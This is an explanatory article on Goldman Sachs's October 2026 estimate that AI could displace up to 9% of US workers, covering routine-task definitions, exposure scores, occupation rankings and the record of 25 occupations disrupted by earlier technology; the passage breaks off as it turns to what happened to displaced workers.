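# Routine jobs in Goldman Sachs's October 2026 analysis of AI displacement

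## Routine jobs and the October 2026 Goldman Sachs note

On 22 October 2026, Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the global economics team at Goldman Sachs, published a research note on how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect employment. Goldman forecasts that AI will eventually raise labour productivity, or output per hour worked, by about 15% in the United States and other developed economies. If that happens, Briggs estimated, AI could displace up to 9% of workers during the transition, and slower hiring would hold employment down by another 3%.

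In the note, Briggs also examined decades of data on how technology has replaced workers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, an article for the business magazine *Fortune*. He found that automation disrupts employment mainly when the economy slows. His main chart tracks the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries, factory machine operators and mechanics, which has fallen mostly in recessions. Briggs inferred that a slowdown would probably speed up job losses from AI, and that those losses would then deepen the slowdown. Two of Goldman's US economists, David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei, had reached a similar view in October 2025. In line with this view, Goldman forecasts no recession in 2027 and expects the larger AI displacement to come later, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *The AI layoff wave never arrived in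 2026*.

Goldman writes notes like this for its clients. Other readers know this one through press accounts, chiefly Lichtenberg's and a longer Chinese article by Zhao Ying (赵颖) for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*. The two accounts agree on the headline figures, and both describe the note's results in more detail than its data.

### What makes a job routine

Economists use "routine" more narrowly than most people do. They class cleaning a building as non-routine work, even though a janitor may do much the same thing every night. The classification comes from *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), in which Autor, Levy and Murnane tried to explain why industries that adopted computers also came to employ more university graduates. They sorted work by what computers do, defining a task as routine "if it can be accomplished by machines following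 explicit programmed rules". Watching the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line are both routine, because an engineer can write out every step in advance.

A task is non-routine if nobody can adequately write down the rules for doing it. Autor and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell." Their examples include driving through city traffic and reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque. Most adults find both easy, so whether a task is routine has little to do with how hard it feels or how much training it takes.

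They also separated cognitive tasks, which handle information, from manual ones, which handle physical things. Together, the two distinctions give four kinds of work. The table shows an example of each from the 2003 paper and the effect they expected computers to have, alongside the jobs from Goldman's chart.

| Kind of work | Example | Expected effect of computers | Jobs named in Goldman's chart |
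|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | A bank teller's repetitive customer service | Replace workers on a large scale | Clerks, secretaries |
| Routine manual | Repetitive assembly | Replace workers on a large scale | Factory machine operators, mechanics |
| Non-routine cognitive | Legal writing | Make workers more productive | None |
| Non-routine manual | Janitorial services | Little effect either way | None |

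To test these expectations, Autor and colleagues matched the task descriptions in a government dictionary of occupations to census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. They scaled the scores for each kind of task so that the 1960 average was 50. By 1998, routine cognitive work had fallen to about 44, after a small rise in the 1960s, while non-routine work that involves managing or persuading people had risen to 62. Routine manual work rose until about 1980 and then fell to 49. The shift away from routine tasks was concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest, and it was barely visible in the 1960s, when most of those industries did not yet have computers.

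A job combines many tasks, so later researchers who needed to count workers classified whole occupations instead. Albanesi, Gregory and colleagues (2013), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, call an occupation routine if its main tasks consist of following explicit instructions and well-defined rules. Such jobs tend to be in the middle of the skill range, while non-routine jobs include both the most and the least skilled. Economists call a shift in employment from the middle towards the two ends job polarisation. By this definition, routine occupations fell from 60% of US employment in 1976 to 40% in 2012.

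Sorting by occupation puts every job in a single category, even when its tasks are mixed. Clerks and secretaries fit the routine cognitive category fairly well, because filing, typing and record-keeping follow set procedures. Machine operators fit the routine manual category. Mechanics are harder to classify, because changing brake pads follows a fixed sequence but tracing an intermittent engine fault takes the kind of judgement that the 2003 definition treats as non-routine. The tasks within an occupation also change. Autor and colleagues attributed almost half of the effect they measured on demand for graduates to new tasks within occupations whose names had stayed the same. A secretary who stops typing letters and starts organising projects is still counted as a secretary in the employment figures, so a falling share of routine jobs reflects only part of computers' effect on routine work.

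### A chart about the past

Goldman's chart of routine jobs is evidence of how earlier machines and software affected workers, not a ranking of jobs by their exposure to AI. The two could differ because the definition of routine work predates present-day AI. In 2003, Autor and colleagues classed tasks as routine if programmers could spell them out in code. They noted that very few computer systems of the time could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments, and they classed medical diagnosis and legal writing as work where computers would help workers. They also wrote that such tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation. Present-day AI systems learn from examples and don't need anyone to write out the rules first, so a task can be non-routine by the 2003 test and still be one they can do.

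Goldman's forward-looking work already extends beyond routine jobs. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) lists administrative assistants and customer service representatives as high-risk occupations, as the history of routine work would suggest, but it also lists computer programmers. Some press coverage of the October note blurs the distinction between jobs at risk from AI and jobs hit by earlier technologies. Zhao presents 25 occupations from the note as those most susceptible to AI, but they include film projectionists, meter readers and photo processors, which earlier technologies had already hit and which Goldman used as historical cases.

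In a 2026 episode of the Goldman Sachs podcast *Exchanges*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who does not work for the bank, said that tasks that are both cognitive and routine were still the most vulnerable at the moment. He gave customer service and back-office work as examples and estimated that eight or nine million Americans work in them. He used "routine" more loosely than the 2003 definition, to mean work with little novelty and little need for judgement or intense social interaction, whether or not anyone could program it step by step. He also said that parts of coding have become "quite routinized", so the category includes some of a programmer's work. Whether routine jobs face the most risk from AI depends partly on which definition is used, and answering the question requires evidence about AI.

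### Exposure, displacement and unemployment

Forecasts about AI and work often mix three quantities that differ greatly in size. Exposure is the degree to which AI could perform or speed up an occupation's tasks. Displacement means that workers leave their jobs because technology has replaced their work, whether or not they soon find new ones. Unemployment covers only people who have no job and are looking for one.

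An insurer might have 100 clerks who each spend a quarter of the week on tasks that AI could do, so 25% of their hours are exposed. If the insurer used AI to clear a backlog of claims and kept all 100 clerks, displacement would be zero. If it cut nine jobs instead, displacement would be 9%. Six months later, seven of those nine clerks might have found other jobs, one might have retired and one might still be looking. Only the last would count as unemployed. If the insurer also stopped replacing clerks who left voluntarily, its workforce would shrink further without more layoffs. This is roughly the sort of loss behind the extra 3% that Briggs attributes to slower hiring.

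Goldman's published figures follow the same descending order. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), a summary from March, estimates that AI could automate tasks accounting for 25% of all US work hours. Its estimate at the time was that 6–7% of workers would be displaced, and that the unemployment rate would rise by 0.6 percentage points if the transition takes a decade. It also counts around 300 million jobs worldwide as exposed to automation, but this figure would be badly misleading as a forecast of job losses.

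Unemployment comes out so much lower mainly because displaced workers do not stay unemployed for long. Zhao relays the note's explanation that some find new jobs quickly and others leave the labour force. Ordinary turnover is also much larger than the estimated displacement. On the podcast, Briggs said that the American economy creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. He estimates that AI will displace 15 million workers over ten years, an average of 1.5 million a year, or about a twentieth of the jobs that disappear anyway. He argued that creating new jobs just 5% faster would be enough to absorb these workers.

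Acemoglu was less sure of this on the same podcast. He said no law of economics makes job creation keep up with job destruction, and since about 1980 the United States has created fewer jobs than before for workers without a college degree. Briggs's low unemployment figure depends on new work arriving in time and on displaced workers being able to do it. In Goldman's March summary, Evan Tylenda, an analyst at the bank, said that people whom AI displaces from knowledge industries may be poorly suited to the jobs most in demand, which range from home healthcare to electrical work.

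### From 6–7% to 9%

The 9% estimate predates the October note. In August 2025 Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong made a baseline estimate that AI would displace 6–7% of the US workforce, already assuming a 15% gain in productivity. Other assumptions gave results from 3% to 14%. In a summary published by Goldman Sachs, they expected unemployment to rise half a percentage point above its trend and said they were sceptical that AI would greatly reduce employment over the next decade.

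In January, Briggs and Dong gave the same 6–7% estimate in "How Concerned Should We Be About a Job Apocalypse?" and put the peak rise in unemployment at about 0.6 percentage points, or one million people, according to Edwards (2026) in *Humans could go the way of horses*. In early March, Fortune (2026) converted the 6–7% into roughly 11 million jobs.

Goldman's estimate rose in June. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), relaying a report by the investment site Seeking Alpha, put the new figure at over 9% and attributed the increase to a change of method. Goldman had previously used the "stock" of unemployed workers, meaning the number without a job at a given time, and now used the "flow" of workers out of their jobs. At the imaginary insurer, the stock after six months is one person and the flow is nine. Goldman still assumed a 15% productivity gain,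 so the estimate rose because it counted more of the people affected, not because Goldman expected more from the technology. The new figure is well within the 3–14% range that Briggs and Dong had given ten months earlier. The word "eliminate" in PYMNTS's headline overstates the estimate, because Briggs expects new jobs to absorb these workers in the long run.

Briggs explained the new number on the *Exchanges* podcast, which Goldman recorded in June and which MIT's *Goldman Sachs Exchanges* (2026) lists under 2 July. He said that around 9% of workers would be "reallocated to new positions", and moments later spoke of "nine percent of workers being displaced by AI", who would have to find new jobs. Lichtenberg contrasts "reallocated" with the October note, which calls these workers displaced. Since Briggs had used both words in June, the change in wording does not by itself show that Goldman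 had become more pessimistic. The change from "around" 9% in June to "up to" 9% in the October note may matter more, because it makes the same figure a ceiling.

The October note is harder to reconcile with what Briggs had said about unemployment. On the podcast he expected the rate to rise by less than one percentage point in any year, as long as the losses were spread enough over the decade. In March he had warned that the effects would be "much larger" if they came early. According to the later note, automation has tended to displace workers in bursts, when the economy is already weak. If a third of the 15 million displacements came in a single recession year, five million people would lose their jobs to AI that year, more than three times the average pace, and they would be looking for work while other employers were cutting back.

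## Which occupations task scores rate as most at risk from AI

Goldman's figure of up to 9% covers the whole economy and does not show which occupations would lose workers. Economists at Goldman and elsewhere rank occupations by task scores, which rate each job's exposure to AI.

### How a task score is built

American researchers usually base task scores on O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that lists the tasks in each occupation. A recent version has 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), a study of how such scores depend on design choices.

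Next, either a person who knows the technology well or an AI model scores each task. The most widely reused scoring rule comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) and covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A task scores 1 if an LLM alone could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality, 0.5 if the LLM would need extra software built around it to do so, and 0 if even that would not be enough.

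The researchers then weight each task by its share of the job and add up the results:

exposure of an occupation = sum of (share of working time × task score)

Methods differ in how they set the weights. Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones, while Mouchel and colleagues used estimates of working time based on surveys of workers. The table applies the formula to two jobs, with invented tasks and numbers.

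| Job | Task | Share of time | Task score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | Check timesheets for errors | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| | Calculate pay and enter it in the payroll system | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| | Answer written questions about payslips | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
| | Settle disputes in person | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| | **Total** | 100% | | **0.70** |
| Interior designer | Write proposals, budgets and orders | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
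| | Draw floor plans and mock-ups | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| | Meet clients and inspect rooms | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| | Supervise installation | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| | **Total** | 100% | | **0.40** |

Payroll clerks' score of 0.70 means that they spend most of their week on tasks AI could speed up a lot. It does not mean that AI will replace 70% of them or can do 70% of their work unaided.

Giving half credit to tasks that need extra software is a judgement that strongly affects the scores. With no credit for such tasks, the clerk would score 0.50 and the designer 0.20. With full credit, they would score 0.90 and 0.60. Researchers often count an occupation as exposed when it scores above 0.5, so the designer would qualify only with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues ran the same check on the 2023 ratings for the whole United States and found 5.5 million workers in occupations above 0.5 with no credit,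 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit.

Scores also depend on who rates the tasks. In the 2023 study, people and the AI model GPT-4 agreed on only about two-thirds of the ratings under the half-credit rule, although their averages for whole occupations were much closer. A ranking of broad groups is therefore more reliable than the exact rank of any one job.

### Goldman's ranking of August 2025

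In August 2025, Briggs and Dong examined more than 800 occupations to judge where AI's productivity gains might lead to job losses. According to Goldman Sachs, they considered factors beyond exposure, including how repetitive the tasks are, how serious an AI tool's errors would be, how the tasks connect with one another, and how much the exposed tasks are worth relative to prevailing wages.

Goldman does not explain how each factor works, but this is the likely reasoning. Payroll recurs every month, so an employer can reuse a tool that works once. A clerk can correct a wrong payslip the following week, whereas an air traffic controller may have no chance to correct a mistake. When tasks are closely connected, it is harder to give one to AI and leave the rest to a person. Automating the exposed tasks saves more money if they make up most of what an employer pays a worker to do.

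The occupations at highest risk on Goldman's list are:

- accountants, auditors and credit analysts
- computer programmers
- customer service representatives and telemarketers
- legal and administrative assistants
- copy editors and proofreaders

At the other end are pharmacists and radiologists, along with air traffic controllers, clergy, photographers, chief executives and residential advisors.

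Goldman's public summary gives no scores or weights, so readers cannot tell how much repetitiveness contributed to a job's place on the list compared with the other factors. The ranking also concerns displacement well into the future. Briggs and Dong estimated that 2.5% of US employment would be at risk if the uses of AI that existed in 2025 spread across the economy, compared with their baseline of 6–7% displacement over the full transition. They wrote that which jobs AI would displace would "remain an open question" until companies had finished adopting it.

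### Adding complementarity in April 2026

Two occupations can have the same exposure score even though AI would replace workers in one and assist them in the other. In April 2026 the Goldman economist Elsie Peng tried to separate these effects, which economists call substitution and augmentation. She combined the bank's existing displacement score with a complementarity index developed by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), according to Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026). A job has high complementarity if AI can automate some of its tasks but the job still needs human judgement, creativity and social skills.

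Goldman's own example compares customer service representatives with interior designers. AI can do some of the work in both jobs, but designers get a higher augmentation score because they have more unstructured tasks and have to be on site more often. In the invented example above, the designer spends 40% of the week with clients or on site, while the clerk spends 10% on disputes that need a person.

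When the scores include complementarity, telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors have the highest substitution risk. Education workers, judges and construction managers have the highest potential for augmentation. Lichtenberg (2026) adds lawyers and physicians as examples of augmentation in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*. Peng used the scores to estimate AI's effect on US payrolls so far and found a net loss of about 16,000 jobs a month.

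Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, use a standard economic formula to show why complementarity matters:

output = (½ × A^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here A is the amount of effective software, H is the amount of human work, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. An analyst with ten hours and ten units of software produces ten reports. If an upgrade makes the software twice as effective, output rises to about 13.3 reports when people and software strongly complement each other (ρ = −1), and to about 14.8 when software can easily replace people (ρ = 0.8).

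Those results are fairly close, but the two cases differ much more in how many hours of the analyst's work are needed. By the same formula, producing the original ten reports takes about 6.7 hours with strong complementarity and 1.8 hours with easy substitution. An employer who needs no more than ten reports could therefore cut the analyst's hours by a third in the first case and by more than four-fifths in the second.

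Even strong complementarity does not guarantee anyone's job, since the employer still needs fewer hours for the same output. Peng argues that augmentation also makes each report cheaper, and customers may buy enough extra reports to raise employment. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of coal increased total coal consumption. Whether it happens in an occupation depends on how much more its customers would buy, which task scores don't measure.

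### How many of the high-risk jobs are routine

The table sorts the jobs on the August and April lists by the 2003 definition of routine work, meaning tasks for which someone could write out the rules in advance. The sorting is rough because most of these jobs combine routine and non-routine tasks.

| Occupation on Goldman's high-risk lists | Work that follows set rules | Work that needs judgement | Fit with "routine" |
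|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Connecting calls, looking up numbers | Handling unusual requests | Good |
| Insurance claims clerks | Checking forms, recording claims | Resolving contradictory claims | Good |
| Administrative assistants | Filing, typing, booking meetings | Organising projects | Good |
| Telemarketers | Reading a sales script | Persuading reluctant customers | Fairly good |
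| Customer service representatives | Answering standard queries | Dealing with unusual complaints | Fairly good |
| Bill collectors | Sending reminders, recording payments | Negotiating repayment | Partial |
| Legal assistants | Filing court documents | Researching a case | Partial |
| Proofreaders and copy editors | Correcting spelling and style | Judging whether an argument works | Partial |
| Accountants and auditors | Reconciling accounts | Deciding whether accounts mislead | Disputed |
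| Credit analysts | Calculating ratios, applying lending rules | Assessing an unusual business | Disputed |
| Computer programmers | Writing standard code | Designing systems, tracing faults | Poor |

Computers have been replacing workers like clerks and telephone operators for decades. Accountants and credit analysts are harder to classify. Steele and Cruz describe the work of insurance underwriters, who price risks from large datasets, as "very formulaic". That description largely fits a credit analyst who assesses ordinary loans, but it fits less well when the analyst has to decide whether a new kind of company will survive.

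Of these occupations, programming fits the traditional category of routine jobs worst. Steele and Cruz count it among the non-routine work that computers made more productive in the late twentieth century, though Acemoglu's remark that parts of coding have become routine suggests that this may be changing.

Neither high-risk list includes routine manual workers, such as the factory machine operators and mechanics in the routine category of Goldman's historical chart. Air traffic controllers and pharmacists follow strict procedures but are on the low-risk list, probably because their mistakes can have serious consequences. Goldman's high-risk jobs therefore overlap with the desk-job half of the routine category and also include professional work outside it.

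### Measures from before widespread AI use

Goldman has published few details of how it made its rankings. Other researchers have scored occupations independently, and their results changed a good deal after LLMs arrived.

Steele and Cruz compare six published measures with a new one of their own. The oldest, from 2017, is by Frey and Osborne. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used nine O\*NET measures of social skill, creativity and dexterity to predict the chance of full automation for 702 occupations. Physical jobs and routine office jobs scored highest, and scores fell steeply as pay rose, roughly as the history of routine work would suggest.

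Webb (2020) instead extracted verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. This method gave high scores to physical and scientific jobs and fairly low scores to office work. The two highest-scoring occupations were wastewater treatment operators and civil engineering technicians. Steele and Cruz suggest that inventors patent robots and scientific tools more often than software built on LLMs. If so, patent counts miss much of what AI can now do in an office, and Webb's scores are a poor guide to current risk.

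Eloundou and colleagues compared their exposure scores for 680 occupations with older measures of how routine each job was, holding pay and several earlier automation scores constant. Their scores run from 0 to 1 and average about 0.3. When an occupation's routine cognitive score was one standard deviation higher, its exposure was 0.07 higher by GPT-4's ratings and 0.04 higher by human ratings. When its routine manual score was one standard deviation higher, its exposure was 0.11 lower in both sets of ratings. Two equally routine jobs can therefore differ greatly in exposure, depending on whether the routine work is cognitive or manual.

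Exposure also rose with qualifications. The researchers estimated that no workers in jobs needing the least preparation were in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with 34.5% of workers in jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree. Many of the highest-scoring jobs were non-routine. Human raters gave the highest scores to survey researchers, writers, and interpreters and translators. GPT-4 rated mathematicians and blockchain engineers highest, followed by court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks. All these ratings were predictions from early 2023, before many people had used the technology at work.

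### Measures based on observed use

Later researchers could study how people actually use AI. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 anonymised American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024 and identified the work activities in each. An occupation scores highly if people often use Copilot for its important activities, if Copilot usually completes them, and if it can handle a large part of each one. The table compares some of these scores with the 2003 categories.

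| Occupational group | Main kind of work | Copilot score |
|---|---|---|
| Media and communication workers | Non-routine cognitive | 0.38 |
| Information and record clerks | Routine cognitive | 0.33 |
| Computer occupations | Non-routine cognitive | 0.29 |
| Financial clerks | Routine cognitive | 0.24 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | Routine cognitive | 0.24 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | Non-routine cognitive | 0.17 |
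| Assemblers and fabricators | Routine manual | 0.11 |
| Metal and plastic workers | Routine manual | 0.10 |
| Building cleaning and pest control workers | Non-routine manual | 0.08 |
| Plant and system operators | Routine manual | 0.04 |

The scores mainly separate desk work from physical work. Among desk jobs, routine and non-routine groups are mixed, with record clerks scoring higher than computer workers and secretaries higher than lawyers. An occupation's score is only weakly correlated with its wage (0.13).

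*Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, found a much stronger link with pay. It introduced a measure called observed exposure, based on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues had rated it feasible for AI and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Anthropic gives full weight to tasks that users hand over entirely and half weight to tasks on which they work with Claude. It then averages the results, weighting each task by the time it takes.

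Computer programmers are the most exposed, with 75% of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are also in the top ten, with 67% covered. The quarter of workers with the highest exposure earn 47% more on average than workers with none. Around 30% of workers have no observed exposure, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and dishwashers.

Goldman's August list and Anthropic's ranking both place programmers and customer service workers among those most at risk. This agreement has some value because Anthropic relied partly on actual use, but it is not a forecast. LLMs could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude's observed use covered 33%.

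Steele and Cruz built their own measure from Claude and ChatGPT data, and it gave less support to the prediction that routine office jobs are most at risk. Teaching, counselling and other social jobs scored highest, partly because so many people ask Claude for lesson plans, while routine office work accounted for relatively few of the tasks that users automated. But the measure depends heavily on assumptions. In the week of Claude data they used, 85% of tasks had no recorded queries, and Steele and Cruz assumed that AI could take on 5% of each of those tasks.

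To reduce their dependence on any one method, they also averaged their measure with five of the published ones. On average, routine office jobs were the most exposed and physical jobs the least. The ranking changed little when they left out Frey and Osborne's older scores. This ranking is the best independent support for the clerical part of Goldman's lists, although it mixes present-day evidence with measures that predate ChatGPT.

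The newest exposure scores shift further towards professional work. Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models rate each task using recent news, research and workplace information, then adjusted the results to fit observed use of Claude. Market research analysts scored 0.89, up from 0.50 in the 2023 ratings, and paralegals scored 0.86, up from 0.53. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. Legal work and business and financial work were the only broad groups whose scores rose, while office and administrative support had one of the largest falls.

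Part of this shift comes from adjusting the new ratings for Claude use. Under the 2023 ratings, the best-paid fifth of workers had 2.8 times the exposure of the worst-paid fifth. In the new ratings, the ratio was 3.9 before the adjustment and 4.9 after it. Mouchel and colleagues warn that the adjustment favours occupations in which people already use Claude, and they recommend the unadjusted ratings for measuring what AI can do.

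The rankings of individual occupations, such as legal assistants, are still unsettled. Goldman lists legal assistants among the jobs at highest risk, and Mouchel and colleagues give paralegals one of the largest increases of any occupation. But Tomlinson and colleagues score legal support workers at 0.06, about the same as construction workers.

European studies show the same broad pattern. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a study of British workers, finds that exposure rises with the skill an occupation requires, the reverse of earlier automation of routine manual and clerical work. Research managers and IT professionals are among the most exposed. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, similarly contrasts generative AI, which reaches well-paid professionals such as software engineers, with industrial robots, which mostly affected manufacturing.

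Professionals can be highly exposed to AI without facing a high risk of displacement. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises work by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who report that well-paid workers tend to be in exposed occupations that also have high complementarity with AI. If so, Peng's adjustment should lower the substitution risk of many professionals relative to clerks, which is consistent with the clerical jobs at the top of the April ranking.

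### Low scores for routine manual work

Routine manual jobs consistently score low on measures from the LLM era. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), an analysis of job postings, workers who press clothes and textiles score 0.057, close to carpenters' helpers at 0.052 and dishwashers at 0.041. The British study ranks process plant, storage and construction workers near the bottom.

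Pressing clothes is very repetitive, but an LLM cannot do it because it is physical work. The scores reflect what AI software can do today, and most of them leave out robots. An assembly-line worker may still lose a job to a machine that has little to do with LLMs. Mouchel and colleagues also note that their evidence comes largely from business and technology reporting, which covers offices better than workshops. They say a low score does not prove that a job is safe.

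On the Goldman Sachs podcast, Acemoglu called the combination of AI and robotics the biggest "wildcard". He estimates that physical tasks make up about half of all work in the US economy, so a breakthrough in robotics would greatly increase the number of jobs AI could affect. Routine manual workers might then move quickly up the risk rankings.

### Why the kind of task matters

Acemoglu puts more weight on routine work than most exposure measures do. He sees the greatest danger in desk work that is also routine, such as customer service. His reasoning depends more on what employers can buy than on what AI models can do. He said most large companies still lack reliable, easy-to-use AI applications and cannot expect each manager to write prompts and check the answers.

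That obstacle matters less for simple, predictable work. He considered coding an exception because the models are already good at it and programmers know enough to correct them. He expected jobs that depend on judgement, such as middle management, to come next if AI agents improve, and jobs built on social interaction to come later still. He expected net job losses of less than 2–4% over the next five years.

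This is compatible with high exposure scores for professionals. A financial analyst may use AI all day and keep the job, while a call centre might need only one dependable product to replace many of its staff. An occupation's exposure score could therefore be a poor guide to which workers lose their jobs first. Acemoglu also expected lower-paid workers to be harmed more, because well-paid people who lose their jobs can often move into other occupations and displace someone else.

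Neil Thompson, also of MIT, argued on the same podcast that the effect on workers depends on which part of the job AI takes over. Satellite navigation automated the most expert part of a taxi driver's work, knowing the streets, so many more people could do the job. The number of drivers rose and their pay fell. Spell-checkers removed the least expert part of a proofreader's work and left harder questions, such as how to structure an argument. Fewer people could do what remained, and those who could earned more.

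Thompson developed this idea with the economist David Autor, who helped write the 2003 definition of routine work. Steele and Cruz cite some early support for it from Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026), a study of job postings in 39 countries. The study found that in the two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

If Thompson is right, the usual method of adding up tasks leaves out an important factor, which is whether AI takes over the easier or harder parts of a job. The payroll clerk's exposure score would be 0.70 in either case. If AI took over the timesheet checks, which fill 30% of the week, the clerk would be left with the harder work of calculating deductions and settling disputes, and might earn more, although the company would probably need fewer clerks. If AI instead took over the calculations that require knowledge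 of tax rules, people with less training could do the job, and pay would probably fall.

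## What happened to 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technology

For evidence of how quickly jobs disappear once a technology makes them redundant, Briggs looked in the October note at 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. According to Zhao, Goldman chose the ones in which technology had reduced demand for workers the most. On average, employment in these occupations fell by about 25% in the five years after the disruption began.

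### The 25 occupations

Zhao names the technology that affected six of the occupations. Bessen (2015) names it for three more in *Toil and Technology*, an article for an International Monetary Fund magazine. The table groups all 25 occupations roughly by kind of work.

| Kind of work | Occupations with a named technology | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical | File clerks (electronic document systems), bookkeepers (accounting software), telephone operators (automated phone systems) | Computer operators, data entry keyers, dispatchers, insurance underwriters, mail sorters, office machine operators, order clerks, payroll clerks, shipping clerks, typists |
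| Printing and photography | Photo processors (digital photography), proofreaders (word processors, spelling and grammar checkers), typesetting operators (desktop publishing) | Binders, prepress technicians |
| Customer-facing | Bank tellers (cash machines, mobile banking), travel agents (online booking) | Bill collectors, cashiers |
| Physical | Meter readers (remotely read smart meters) | Film projectionists, longshoremen |

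Digital projectors probably disrupted the work of projectionists, and shipping containers probably disrupted the work of longshoremen. More than half of the 25 occupations are clerical, and most of those fit the routine cognitive category. The sample has no mechanics and little factory work outside printing and photography, so it covers only part of the routine work in Goldman's historical chart.

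The technologies also reduced demand in different ways. A spelling checker does part of a proofreader's work. Online booking lets customers do the travel agent's work themselves. Digital photography meant that far fewer people had film to develop. Photo processors lost nearly 60% of their jobs in five years, the largest fall among the 25 occupations.

A 25% fall over five years is about 5.6% a year, and a 60% fall is about 17% a year. Declines this large are unusual. In federal data on 669 US occupations from 1999 to 2018, only about 15% shrank by a quarter or more per decade. Goldman's 25 occupations shrank that much, on average, in five years.

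### More departures or fewer hires

An occupation can shrink because more people leave or because fewer people join. The separation rate is the number of people who leave their jobs in a year, through quits, layoffs or other exits, as a share of employment. The hiring rate is the same measure for people who start jobs.

Goldman found that separation rates rose in 19 of the 25 occupations, by 3.8 percentage points on average. Hiring rates fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. In 17 occupations, the change in separations contributed more to the decline than the change in hiring.

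In a hypothetical occupation with 1,000 workers, where 200 people normally leave and 200 join each year, applying both of Goldman's averages would mean that 238 leave and 193 join in the first year. The occupation would lose 45 jobs, 38 of them because of the extra departures. At the same rates, employment would be about 21% lower after five years, fairly close to Goldman's 25%. The comparison is rough because Goldman's averages may cover only occupations in which each rate moved in the expected direction.

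Goldman concludes that analysts should watch AI-related layoffs for early signs of displacement, since hiring plans may respond more slowly. The historical figures support this only in part, because separations include people who quit, and workers in a shrinking occupation have good reason to leave before they lose their jobs.

Openings can also fall sharply while the hiring rate stays steady. If photo shops employ 10,000 people and hire 2,000 a year, their hiring rate is 20%. If employment then falls to 4,000 and the shops hire 800 a year, the rate is still 20%, but there are 60% fewer openings for newcomers.

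Early research on AI suggests that hiring matters more now than it did with earlier technology. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employers seem to be adjusting mainly by hiring fewer young workers. If that continues, much of AI's effect on jobs won't show up in layoff announcements.

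### Larger losses when unemployment rose

The 25 occupations shrank faster when the wider economy was weak. According to Lichtenberg, their employment fell by about an additional 4% for each percentage point that national unemployment rose in the five years after the disruption began.

The table applies this result to the 2001 and 2008 recessions, using official unemployment rates. It is an illustration, not a Goldman estimate. It shows two versions because the size of the rise in unemployment depends on when it is measured.

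| | 2001 recession | 2008 recession |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment when the recession began | 4.3% (March 2001) | 5.0% (December 2007) |
| Unemployment at its later peak | 6.3% (June 2003) | 10.0% (October 2009) |
| **Extra fall in employment, using the peak** | **8%** | **20%** |
| Unemployment five years after the start | 4.7% (March 2006) | 7.9% (December 2012) |
| **Extra fall in employment, using the five-year change** | **About 2%** | **About 12%** |

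Using the peak, an occupation with 100,000 workers would lose an extra 8,000 jobs in the first case and 20,000 in the second. Adding these losses to the average fall of 25% would be wrong, because that average probably already includes occupations that went through recessions.

Some of the extra losses would have happened without any new technology. If the labour force stays the same size, a one-point rise in unemployment means about 1% fewer people have jobs. A 4% fall is much larger, but some occupations always lose more jobs than others in a recession. People take fewer holidays, for example, so travel agents lose business even if nobody books online.

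A fairer test would compare the 25 with equally recession-prone occupations that technology had not disrupted. Neither Zhao nor Lichtenberg mentions such a comparison. The United States has also had only a few recessions since 1980, so many of the 25 may have gone through the same ones. If so, the result rests on fewer than 25 independent episodes.

### What happened to the workers

An occupation's employment figures do not show what happened to the people who left it. Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels studied what happened to such workers in April 2026, using surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. For each decade since 1980, they identified the occupations where technology had reduced employment most sharply and tracked people who lost jobs in them.

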